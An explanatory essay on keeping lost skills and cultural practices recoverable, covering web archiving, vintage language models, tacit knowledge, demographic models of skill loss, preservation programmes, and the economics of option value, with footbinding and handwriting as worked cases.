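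The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* reports a smaller figure of 23 major publications. This figure is less reliable because it counts sites that block a crawler called ia_archiverbot, and the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, told Nieman Lab that his service does not use that crawler.

The blocks also weaken the protection of having several copies. BGR's *The Internet's Historical Archives Are In Danger, And AI Is To Blame* reports that 240 of the 241 sites blocked Common Crawl as well. If a local newspaper shuts down in 2030, the only copy of its site might be on its own server, which the receivers could switch off.

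### What archives are doing and what it costs

The Internet Archive has limited bulk downloads and is negotiating with publishers. It has also had to defend the Wayback Machine against waves of automated traffic. Its *An Update on Wayback Machine Access* (2026) says that these defences sometimes block real people by mistake. For a historian who is blocked, the page is effectively missing, at least until the archive fixes the error.

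In Britain, Denmark, France and some other countries, the law lets national libraries copy the national web without asking each publisher, but often restricts access to the copies. In Britain, readers have to go to a library building to see most of the collection. Such archives can also become unavailable. A cyberattack in October 2023 took down the British Library's systems, and its web archive was still offline more than a year later. The Financial Times reported that recovery would cost the library £6 million to £7 million.

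A small country can pool its records, as Aruba has done. Colonial rule scattered the island's papers among several countries. Aruba's national library and other institutions have since put together a digital collection of several hundred thousand items, many in the local language, Papiamento.

Storage is usually the cheap part of preserving records. The Internet Archive has estimated that keeping a gigabyte permanently costs it about $2, though AI data centres have since pushed up the price of storage. At that rate, keeping 200 hours of film of weavers at work, at 5 gigabytes an hour, would cost $2,000. Keeping copies at three institutions would cost $6,000, which is less than two months' pay for the music teacher on $50,000 a year.

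Describing the film costs more. If an assistant paid $30 an hour needed four hours to list what each hour of film shows, describing 200 hours would cost $24,000. Documentation is also expensive in the Canadian costing of language programmes, at about C$100,000 a year per community even with regional centres. Most of that work, such as writing dictionaries, needs people.

### Language models with a cut-off date

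Researchers have started to train language models only on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) calls these vintage models and describes one trained on text up to the end of 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on English text from 1700 to 1913.

The main difficulty is keeping later text out. Scanned books carry modern library stamps and catalogue notes, and one earlier model trained on nineteenth-century London texts sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues report that another model, talkie, could name the American president of 1936. They filtered their own collection heavily, then measured the probability that their model, TypewriterLM, assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It gave lower probabilities to events after 1913 than to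 earlier ones, while a modern model gave about the same probability to both. They taught TypewriterLM to answer questions using answers that were each made up almost entirely of words from a single old passage, but they had a modern chatbot write the first thousand questions.

A vintage model would be a poor way to learn basket-making. TypewriterLM scored 43% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 77% for a small modern model and about 25% for guessing. If the schoolteacher asked it how long to soak willow, it might invent an answer in convincing Edwardian prose. An ordinary search of the same books would be safer, because it would return a real passage with an author and a date.

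Such models could be more useful for checking a reconstruction. If someone in the village produced an "old weavers' song" for Creel Day, a model trained on text from before 1913 could identify phrases that would have been improbable at the time. A historian could then investigate those phrases, though they would not prove the song a fake, since few weavers' songs were ever printed.

Anything these models write is AI-generated, whatever its style. If people post it online unlabeled, it could end up in a later collection of historical text. *Chronologic* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for such models, warns that students who ask a model to speak for the past have no easy way to tell an accurate answer from a caricature.

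### Whose culture gets into the archive

Old records mostly contain what educated and well-connected people wrote down. For this reason, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which studied conversations between people and a 1930 model, cautions against treating such a model as a typical person of its time. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from one collection of Harvard Library books. Proceedings of the Old Bailey, the London criminal court where servants and street sellers gave evidence, make up 0.07%.

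People who revive a practice from such records may therefore restore somebody else's idea of it. In the Internet Archive's podcast series, the writer Helen Nde and the folklorist Laura Gibbs discuss how colonial collectors distorted African folktales, and how much a tale loses when a collector turns a live performance into text. A storyteller who relearned the tales from those books could repeat the collectors' mistakes.

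This is a strong objection to relying on old archives alone, but a poor reason to keep fewer records. Archivists can't interview a weaver from 1900, but they can still record the kinds of people earlier collectors ignored. The same series describes church cookbooks, in which women wrote down regional cooking that libraries rarely thought worth keeping, and archives that gay and transgender people built because official ones left them out. When researchers use older collections to set the target, they can also state whose practice the records describe.

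### Traditions that people do not want copied

Some communities would prefer that outsiders not hold records of their traditions. In 1994 the chairman of the Hopi Tribe in Arizona asked museums to close their field notes on the Hopi to anyone without the tribe's permission, partly because some of the notes described ceremonies that even many Hopi are not supposed to know about. More recently, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media refused to give technology companies the approximately 300 hours of recorded speech it had collected to build its own language tools.

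A community can preserve a record without publishing it. Mukurtu, a free archiving program first developed with Warumungu people in central Australia, lets a community decide who can see each item, for example only women or only members of certain families. A community could also store an encrypted copy of a recording in a distant library and keep the only key, which would protect the recording from a local fire without letting the librarians watch it.

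Restricting access to records makes loss more likely, because there are fewer copies and fewer people who know what they contain. A community may accept that risk, or may prefer a ceremony to end with its last rightful performer. The ceremony might then be impossible to recover, but an outsider who secretly recorded it so it could be revived would have broken one of the rules that defined it. A community that chooses a sealed archive also has to decide who may open it after the present elders die.

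## Keeping skills alive through human teaching

Even an archive that anyone can open leaves out part of most skills. People who can ride a bicycle can't say how they stay upright, and parents teach children to ride by holding the saddle rather than reading them instructions. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) uses this example to introduce tacit knowledge, which people have not put fully into words or symbols, and perhaps cannot. Explicit knowledge, such as a diagram or a recipe, lasts as long as somebody keeps a copy. Tacit knowledge mostly passes from one person to another through demonstration and practice, and it can die out if nobody learns it.

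A practice can disappear while its manuals survive, because people who write manuals leave out what their readers already know. "Soak the willow until it bends easily" is enough for someone who has handled well-soaked willow, but a beginner has to guess how easily it should bend. A beginner with only a manual also has no one to watch their hands and point out mistakes. Writing everything down would be a huge job. *The cultural evolution of technology* estimates that an instruction manual for Inuit technology would run to hundreds of pages.

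People sometimes recover a skill without a teacher. Modern archaeologists have taught themselves to make Stone Age flint tools, a craft long extinct in industrial societies. But relearning can take as long as the original invention, and as MacKenzie points out, there are limits to how well anyone can tell whether the archaeologists work as the original toolmakers did.

### Whether nuclear weapons can be uninvented

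MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that humanity could partly forget how to make nuclear weapons, although most people assume physicists have published too much about them for that to happen. If designers stopped work for about two generations and trained no successors, a later state would have to reinvent the bomb to some extent, even with the old documents in hand.

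In interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, designers said that computer models only approximate an explosion, and that knowing when to trust a model takes judgement, which newcomers learn by working beside experienced colleagues. A new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried to put the knowledge into a secret textbook but gave up.

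The history of other countries' programmes supports them. The table uses their approximate dates.

| Country | Start | First test | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A spy's diagram and description of the American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked on the American bomb |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known help with the design |
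| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Some data that Soviet advisers left behind |

If explicit knowledge were enough, the Soviet Union should have been much faster than the United States. Its scientists later said they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The British wrote a manual from memory and still couldn't make an exact copy. They could never cast the explosive parts in precisely the right shape, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

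These dates don't show how long it would take to rebuild the skill, because each programme in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or uranium, and the programmes differed in money, equipment and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate the time in months or years, and expect only that the effort would become "quite considerable" after a long enough break. They give three reasons not to exaggerate the difficulty: a later state would know that a bomb can work, it could hire people with related experience in nuclear power or conventional explosives, and it might settle for a cruder weapon. The designers' testimony also calls for some caution, because many of them opposed a nuclear test ban and so had a reason to stress how much they learned from testing.

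This kind of forgetting is useful to people who want disarmament to last. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

The laboratories also lost some knowledge by accident when the United States stopped testing for three years from 1958. During the pause, designers grew more confident in their computer programs, especially after some senior staff left. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. Losing experienced people had thus made the remaining staff more confident but less able to spot an error. The United States stopped testing again in 1992, and Gusterson (2005) describes laboratories trying to train new scientists to maintain weapons they cannot test.

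### Two returns through outside teachers

A community that has lost a skill can sometimes learn it from neighbours who kept it. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) reports that the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland lost several important tools after an epidemic in the 1820s. The disease killed many of the older people who knew how to make them, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. When explorers visited in the 1850s and early 1860s, the community had no kayaks, no bows and arrows, and no leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used to catch fish. Without these tools, they could no longer hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams.

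The Polar Inuit remembered that these tools existed but could not make them. In about 1862, a group of Inuit from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, arrived and showed them how. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow.

Some researchers blame the loss partly on a shortage of driftwood, although people could have made bows from other materials. Physical evidence fits a fairly recent loss. *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015) re-examines a kayak found in the region in 1921 and concludes that local people kept up their own kayaking tradition until shortly before the colonial period.

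The Polar Inuit had roughly forty years to recover the tools by themselves, and a strong reason to try, but did not succeed. With teachers, they recovered them quickly and with little effort. They first regained the Baffin Islanders' large, wide kayak, rather than the slim kind used in West Greenland. Their kayaks took another half-century to become more like the West Greenland ones.

Hawaiians recovered long-distance navigation in a similar way. Their ancestors had sailed between Hawaii and Tahiti without instruments, but those voyages ended several centuries before Europeans arrived. In the 1970s a group in Honolulu built a double-hulled canoe, *Hōkūleʻa*, to show that such voyages had been possible. No Hawaiian knew how to navigate it, so they turned to Mau Piailug from the Micronesian island of Satawal, who had learned navigation from his grandfather as a small boy. In 1976 he guided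 the canoe about 2,500 miles to Tahiti by the stars, the swells and the flight of birds.

Hawaiians did not learn the skill from a single voyage. In 1978 the canoe capsized on a trip without Piailug, and a crew member, Eddie Aikau, was lost at sea. A young Hawaiian, Nainoa Thompson, then asked Piailug to come back and teach. Thompson also studied the movements of the stars in a planetarium, and in 1980 he navigated to Tahiti and back. In 2007 Piailug initiated Thompson and four other Hawaiians as master navigators.

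It took about four years to go from relying on a navigator from Satawal to having a Hawaiian one, and more than thirty to have Hawaiian masters with full authority to train others. Hawaiians can again cross the ocean without instruments, so by that measure the skill has returned. But nobody can tell how close Thompson came to the methods of the old Hawaiian navigators, because he combined Micronesian teaching with his own observations. He learned from an unbroken line of teachers, but that line runs through Satawal. It could easily have ended there, since few young people on the island were learning navigation when Piailug agreed to teach outsiders.

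### How many learners a skill needs

Skills can also fade without an epidemic, through small copying errors in each generation. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, models how this depends on the size of a group. In the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or a successful experiment. A larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional, whom the next generation can then copy. The average level of skill changes in each generation by:

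change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of people who learn from one another. α is how far learners typically fall short of the person they copy, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. β is how widely their results vary. Skill holds steady when the two parts of the formula cancel out, which gives the critical number of learners:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

For a difficult skill such as building a seagoing canoe, let α be 8 and β be 1. The critical number of learners is then about 1,670. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by 0.87 each generation, but with 800 it falls by 0.74. For an easier skill with an α of 6, the critical number is about 227, so 800 people would keep improving at it. A shrinking group can therefore get better at simple skills while losing complicated ones.

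Better teaching can make up for a smaller group. If good instruction reduced α from 8 to 7, the critical number would fall from 1,670 to about 616, and 800 people could keep the canoe. In this model, reducing the typical shortfall by one unit has the same effect as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7.

The formula also shows why outside teachers are valuable. After five generations with 800 learners, average canoe-building skill would have fallen by 3.7. If the group then grew back to 4,000 people, it would need a little over four generations to recover. But if a visitor arrived who was as skilled as the best builder before the decline, everyone could copy the visitor, and the average would return to its old level in one generation. With only 800 learners, the average would then start falling again unless visitors kept coming or the teaching improved.

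### The argument about Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one site, Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones disappear at around the same time, although fish had once been a major food. Stone tools improved somewhat, which fits the model's prediction that easier skills can survive in a small group.

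Henrich estimates that about 800 Tasmanians were learning such skills from one another. He rejects the idea that Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed in a cool coastal climate, because people in colder Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, kept bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing.

The anthropologist Dwight Read was an early critic. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* cites his work for the objection that some small populations keep highly complex technologies.

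*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) disputes both the evidence and the model. It argues that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one involved little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. After dropping them, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. If a small population loses its most difficult skills first, Tasmanians should have lost these before bone points. This is a serious objection to the Tasmanian case, and Henrich's evidence for the other losses is weaker, since he acknowledges that Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing tools.

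The dispute over the model is about whom people copy. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies in which people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. If they learned only from their parents, group size would have no effect. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that people often learn from a parent first and later copy someone better. Even if people copy the best performers only a little, the critical number stays the same and skill just rises or falls more slowly. This answers the objection about parents, but the model still requires learners who can recognise and reach an expert.

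Comparisons between societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another explanation, such as the risk of food shortages, and only two showed an effect of population. Henrich and colleagues object that a census is the wrong measure, because a group of 500 people who regularly meet their neighbours may be learning from thousands. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports that larger populations had more varied and complex tools among 40 farming and herding groups. But larger societies also tend to have more specialists, which could produce the same pattern. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) shows that the effect of population is much weaker under another definition of complexity.

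Experiments don't settle the matter either. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes flew further over the generations when people could study one earlier plane, but not when they could study two or four. People with more planes to study may have had too much to remember.

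Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) later said in *Reply to Henrich et al* that they had never denied that population size could matter and had only rejected using it to explain the archaeological record. Henrich and colleagues said that little in the theory depends on Tasmania. Both sides can therefore accept that a skill is at risk when learners have few good people to copy. But nobody has measured α and β well enough to tell a ministry whether a craft needs 60 practitioners or 600.

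### The chance that a chain breaks

A simpler calculation covers only whether anyone passes the skill on, and leaves out the quality of the skill. Suppose each teacher has a 50% chance of dying, moving away or giving up before training a successor. If the teachers' fates are independent, the chance that all n of them fail within a generation is 0.5^n.

Teachers rarely fail independently, however. An epidemic, a war, a ban or a single budget cut can stop all of them at once. If the chance of such an event is 5% per generation, the chance of a break becomes:

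0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5^n

| Teachers | Independent | With a 5% shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

The first few teachers greatly reduce the risk in both columns. After about ten, adding more in the same place reduces it almost no further, because nearly all the remaining risk is shared. Over four generations, ten teachers who face the shared risk have about a 19% chance of losing the skill.

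Spreading the teachers out works better. If five live in each of two regions that never suffer the same disaster, the chance of losing the skill in both within a generation is 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.6%. The Polar Inuit recovered kayak making because the epidemic that struck them had not wiped out the kayak makers on Baffin Island. Teachers in different towns are less independent if they all depend on one grant, since losing it would affect them all.

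### Programmes that keep a skill in use

The best-known example of deliberately keeping skills alive is the Ise Shrine in Japan, where carpenters rebuild the main buildings every twenty years. The custom dates from 690, and the most recent rebuilding, in 2013, was the sixty-second. Craftspeople also remake more than 1,500 sacred objects, including textiles, swords and lacquerware. The twenty-year interval allows a carpenter to help as a beginner in their twenties, do the main work in their forties and supervise in their sixties. If the rebuildings were sixty years apart, hardly anyone who had worked on one would still be working at the next.

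The buildings' long survival is good evidence that the method works, but the record isn't continuous. During the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, the main rebuildings stopped for more than 120 years. No carpenter from before the gap could have taught one who worked after it. The shrine could start again because the priests had records and carpenters elsewhere in Japan had kept building in wood. Historians think some details of the buildings changed, however. The method is also expensive. The 2013 rebuilding cost roughly ¥55 billion, or more than $500 million at the time.

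Since the 1950s, the Japanese government has also designated individuals as holders of important traditional skills, such as pottery, weaving and puppet theatre. People usually call them Living National Treasures. There are a little over a hundred at any time, and each receives ¥2 million a year, partly to train successors. A separate scheme sensibly supports people who make the materials and tools that other crafts need, because a lacquer artist can't work for long if the last person who makes the right brushes retires.

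The scheme protects the highest level of a craft better than the trade around it. Employment in Japan's officially recognised traditional craft industries fell from nearly 300,000 in the late 1970s to fewer than 70,000 by the 2010s. A grant to one master can keep a technique alive, but it doesn't create customers for the master's pupils. There is also no good estimate of how many techniques would have disappeared without the grants.

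UNESCO's 2003 Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage has extended this approach to more than 180 countries. Members agree to list living practices on their territory and help pass them on, and they can nominate endangered ones for an urgent list. Vietnam's Xoan singing, a style performed at village temples in spring, went on the urgent list in 2011, when most people who could teach it were old. After local guilds trained younger singers, UNESCO moved it to its ordinary list in 2017.

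That case is encouraging but weak evidence about the convention as a whole. Governments choose which practices to nominate and report on their own progress. Practices with energetic communities are also more likely both to reach the list and to recover. A better test would follow similar listed and unlisted practices and count the people under thirty who could perform each one without help.

### Skills that AI now performs

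Not every skill that people hand over to AI needs a special effort to keep it alive. One useful test is whether a beginner working alone can tell a good result from a bad one. Someone relearning long division can check the answer, so a textbook would probably be enough. A doctor learning to spot small growths in the bowel can't know which ones she missed, and a pupil may not see why an argument fails. Skills like these need teachers who still practise, especially if the skills take years to learn or mistakes are dangerous. The case for regular practice is also strong where people are supposed to check an AI system's work, since weapons designers became more confident in their computer programs as experienced staff left.

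AI offers a way to recover lost skills that was not available to the Polar Inuit. A system that performs a skill can demonstrate it at any hour and correct a learner's attempts, as Go players have found. This could make many skills far easier to recover. It would help much less if people wanted the skill back because the system had failed or they no longer trusted it. An AI system may also do the job in a way that people cannot copy.

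The number of practitioners affects both whether a return can happen and how long it takes. Suppose a profession once had 1,000 people who could work without AI, and each practitioner can train two newcomers every ten years. Ignoring retirements, a reserve of 50 practitioners would grow to 150, then 450, then 1,350, so a full return would take thirty years. A reserve of 200 would pass 1,000 in twenty years. Maintaining even the smaller reserve requires steady recruitment. If training lasts ten years and people then work for thirty, a reserve of 50 needs about 17 trainees at any time, and more if some drop out.

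Without a reserve, the deadline for starting to train newcomers comes before the last original worker retires. In the hypothetical profession where 25 of the 1,000 original workers retire each year, the last of them leaves forty years after AI arrives. But only those with at least ten years left can see a newcomer through the whole training. If the profession started in year 10, it would have 500 such teachers, enough for 1,000 newcomers. In year 20 it would have 250, enough for 500, and by year 30 it would have almost none. Letting newcomers change teachers partway through would help a little. The teachers would also need to have kept working without AI, or they would be teaching a skill they had last used decades before.

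## When keeping a change reversible is worth the cost

Maintaining a reserve of fifty practitioners or an archive of films costs money even if no one ever needs it. Economists call the benefit of such spending option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The idea comes from two papers on land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked whether to log a virgin redwood forest or keep it for recreation. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. Both concluded that planners who treat the average expected outcome as certain will make irreversible choices too often.

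Keeping a change reversible can be worth the cost even for planners who don't mind risk, as Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Waiting lets them find out more before they choose.

### Dropping handwriting now or waiting

Suppose an education ministry is thinking of ending handwriting lessons and teaching pupils only to type. Over the next ten years, this would free school time worth $100 million. After that, the result depends on whether handwriting helps children learn to read and remember. If it doesn't (a 60% chance), the change brings another $300 million in benefits. If it does (a 40% chance), the change causes $400 million of harm. The ministry will know which in ten years, because other countries are already dropping the lessons. These figures are invented, and the later amounts are already discounted for the delay.

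If nobody could ever restore the lessons, the ministry's choices would have these expected values, in millions of dollars:

- Drop the lessons now: 100 + 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 400 = 120
- Keep them for good: 0
- Wait ten years and drop them only if that is harmless: 0.6 × 300 = 180

A ministry that compared only the two immediate commitments would drop the lessons. Waiting is better, though it gives up the $100 million. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the value of the option as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment. Here, that is $180 million − $120 million, or $60 million.

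Waiting is worthwhile only because the ministry learns something in the meantime. If it knew no more in ten years than it does now, dropping the lessons then would be worth just $20 million. Learning by waiting is difficult with cultural change because some effects appear only in places that have made the change. If every country waits for the others, none of them will learn about those effects. A trial in a few hundred schools would be more useful than a national delay.

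### How a possible return changes the choice

Now suppose the ministry can try to bring handwriting back if dropping it proves harmful. The attempt costs C, succeeds with probability p and, if it succeeds, prevents all of the later harm:

value of dropping now = 120 + 0.4 × (400p − C)

The ministry would make the attempt only if 400p were greater than C. Otherwise the value stays at 120.

| Chance of return | Value if a return costs $50 million | Value if it costs $150 million |
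|---|---|---|
| 90% | 244 | 204 |
| 60% | 196 | 156 |
| 20% | 132 | 120 |

Waiting is still worth 180. The ministry should therefore drop the lessons at once if a return is 90% likely, at either cost, or 60% likely at the lower cost. It should wait in the other three cases. However, if a return took so long that it prevented only half of the harm, the best figure in the table would fall from 244 to 172, and waiting would be better.

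The table also shows how much a better chance of a return is worth. Suppose a small reserve of handwriting teachers would raise that chance from 20% to 90%, and a return would cost $50 million. The value of dropping the lessons then rises by $112 million, to $244 million. If the reserve costs $30 million, dropping the lessons and keeping the reserve is worth $214 million, more than either waiting or dropping them with no reserve.

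In practice the ministry won't know p. *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (Mäler, 2002) shows that when people are unsure whether a change is reversible, the best amount of change lies between what would be best if it were reversible and what would be best if it weren't. This holds even if they expect to learn nothing more.

The general advice to hold back is less reliable when a change can be made to different degrees. Mäler finds that if people can partly undo a change at a cost, expecting better information later can make the best first step either smaller or larger. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had thought, but fails if people are very reluctant to accept less now in exchange for more later.

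Estimates of how much option value matters vary widely. OECD describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. The chance to learn more for a year before committing was worth over 75% of what people would pay for the cleaner water. In a study of Costa Rican forests, option value justified some extra conservation but mattered less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. If culture is more like the forests, the ministry should put most of its effort into finding out what handwriting does for children.

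### The case for paying, and what is wrong with it

The argument for spending money to keep a return possible has five premises:

1. Nobody yet knows whether the change will do more harm than good.
2. People will learn more while they can still act on it.
3. Without some effort now, a return will become much less likely or much more expensive.
4. That effort costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.
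5. If the change turns out to be harmful, people will want to reverse it.

**Delay also causes irreversible losses.** Sunstein makes this point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions is as hard to recover as a stable climate. Similarly, a child who spends three hours a week on handwriting won't get those hours back. This is a reason not to wait, but only when the losses from waiting are large. In the example, the ministry should drop the lessons immediately if doing so would bring more than $160 million in benefits over the first ten years, even if nobody could ever bring the lessons back. Keeping a reserve of teachers also avoids most of the delay.

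Keeping an old practice available can protect an injustice. For centuries, many Chinese families bound their young daughters' feet so tightly that the bones deformed. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explains the custom as a convention of the marriage market. Families feared that a girl with natural feet would not find a husband, so stopping alone was risky. If officials in 1900 had asked for ten more years of evidence before acting, another ten years' worth of girls would have had their feet bound.

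This objection succeeds wherever the first premise is false. Footbinding is an example, because people knew without further research that it crippled those who underwent it. An option to return can also have negative value, because somebody else may use it. If a woman has just gained the right to divorce, her husband's power to restore the old law is a threat to her. People who end a serious wrong therefore have good reason to make the change hard to reverse.

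A society that can always reverse a change may never commit to it, and some benefits arrive only when people believe the change will last. Few publishers would print schoolbooks in a new alphabet if they expected parliament to restore the old one next year. The end of footbinding also depended on commitment. According to UC San Diego's *It takes a village or 10*, Mackie considers the "pivotal innovation" to have been associations of parents who publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet. A public pledge could reassure other parents because it was hard to drop quietly.

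People sometimes choose their own constraints, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast (Elster 1983, *Sour Grapes*). Being able to go back, though, is different from constantly reconsidering. A country can settle on typing for thirty years, tell schools and employers so, and still pay a few people to teach handwriting. For big personal decisions, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommends smaller steps that leave a way out, such as living together before marrying. This approach suits a school system, which can start with some of its schools, but it is less useful for a convention such as an alphabet, where a partial change leaves everybody worse off.

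### Whose wishes should count

The fifth premise is the weakest, because people who grow up after a change may be quite happy with it. Elster calls a desire that has adjusted to what is available an adaptive preference, like that of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In a preface to Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton sets out two of Elster's objections to judging a policy by how well it satisfies such desires. The first is that if people would adapt to any policy, their satisfaction doesn't help in choosing one. The second is that people who are satisfied with what they have might still have been better off with something else, as the fox would have been with the grapes.

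Both points apply to handwriting. Pupils will probably not miss it if they never learn it, but be glad of it if they do. Still, it would be wrong to dismiss every preference that people have adapted to their circumstances. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many are perfectly rational, and proposes using the person's own appraisal to separate the good from the bad. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) looks instead at how the preference arose. It objects to covert influence, in which people act on causes they could not be aware of at the time, and contrasts this with deliberately changing what one wants.

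The ministry could use both ideas by explaining to a group of school leavers how their schooling had shaped their liking for typing, teaching them handwriting for a year, and then asking again which they preferred. If most still preferred to type, that would be a fairly strong reason to leave things as they are, though not a conclusive one, since a year of lessons at eighteen is very different from learning to write at six.

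People cannot try out deeper changes this way. Philosophers call an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have known without it and also changes what they care about. Becoming a parent is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses parents who must decide, usually before their deaf child is three, whether the child should have a cochlear implant. The child will grow up in either a hearing or a deaf community and, as an adult, will find it hard to judge the other life. A generation that changes its culture makes a similar choice for its children.

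Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find that testing whether a policy makes people better off in their own opinion gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy with the result either way. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone when judged beforehand and good when judged afterwards. If so, two generations can disagree about a change without either being mistaken.

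Giving the last word to any one group leads to trouble:

- **Those before the change.** The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune, and who tells his wife to regard him as dead if he ever loses his ideals. A society that treated its own future in this way could never learn that it had been wrong. Many parents in the China of 1850 would presumably have voted to keep footbinding.
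- **Those who live through it.** They know both conditions, but they also suffer the disruption. As footbinding fell out of favour, some husbands who wanted to look modern abandoned their wives, and people mocked women with bound feet in public, according to TRC Leiden's *Chinese Lotus Shoes*. A woman in that position might have condemned the reform because of how others treated her, even if she was glad for her daughter.
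- **Those who come after.** If only they count, any change that wins people over is justified, including one that wins them over by deceiving them.

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher of decision-making, proposes combining a person's past, present and future preferences in a weighted sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports L. A. Paul's objection that this treats a person's future self as a stranger. The objection mostly doesn't apply to societies, because later generations are other people. But somebody has to choose the weights, and different weights led to opposite conclusions about the decline of essay writing.

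We can partly solve this problem by letting people alive now decide whether to keep a change reversible and people alive later decide whether to reverse it. People now need only think it reasonably likely that later people will want the choice. This doesn't settle how much people now should give up to preserve that choice, and it gives the wrong answer if the choice mainly threatens someone, as the option of reviving footbinding would.

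### Three rules tested on two cases

A government could apply these ideas through a fixed limit, a price or a duty. A fixed limit would forbid any change that lowered the chance of a return below some level, such as a 50% chance if $50 million were spent on it. A price would add a charge to each option based on how much it reduced the value of a possible return. A duty would allow the change but require someone to maintain what a return would need, such as records and teachers.

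In Taiwan, the share of adult women with bound feet fell from 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920, according to *What led to the demise of foot binding*. That is too fast for new generations alone to explain, so many women must have taken off their bindings. Families could have resumed the custom, but these women's feet did not recover. Bossen and Gates (2017), in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, draw on interviews with 1,800 elderly women, many of whom had bound feet. In a chapter available online from Stanford University Press, they describe the most tightly bound feet as "essentially irreversible" and say that walking without bindings could be painful or even impossible.

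A fixed limit on irreversible change therefore bans foot-binding if it protects girls' feet, but if it protects the custom, it forbids the reform as soon as a revival becomes unlikely. Exempting changes for the better would solve this, but the government would then have to judge which changes are better, and a fixed limit is attractive mainly because it avoids that judgement.

Assigning a value to reversibility works better. Being able to resume footbinding is worth nothing to the girls, while each year of delay does them permanent harm, so the valuation counts against waiting. But the result depends on who assigns the value. A panel of parents in 1890 who expected natural feet to ruin their daughters' marriages could have put a high value on being able to resume the practice.

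Reformers deciding how long to defend the public pledges against foot-binding would also have needed to know why families bound their daughters' feet. Bossen and Gates argue that binding kept young girls sitting still to spin and weave, and that it died out when factories made their handwork worthless. If so, a revival was unlikely as long as the factories stayed. If Mackie is right that families did it so their daughters could marry, they might have resumed the custom once enough of them expected others to do so, and the pledges were worth defending for longer.

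It would be monstrous to train people to bind feet just so that the custom could be revived. Photographs, shoes and the women's own testimony are worth keeping to help people understand the custom, not to revive it. The duty to maintain the means of return therefore needs an exception for practices that seriously harm people who cannot refuse them.

Recent experience in the United States suggests that the decline of handwriting is still fairly easy to reverse. The Common Core school standards, which most states adopted from 2010, did not require cursive (joined-up) writing. More than twenty states have since required it, including California from 2024. They could do so quickly because many teachers had learned cursive as children. A state that tries to restore it in 2060 may have to train its teachers first.

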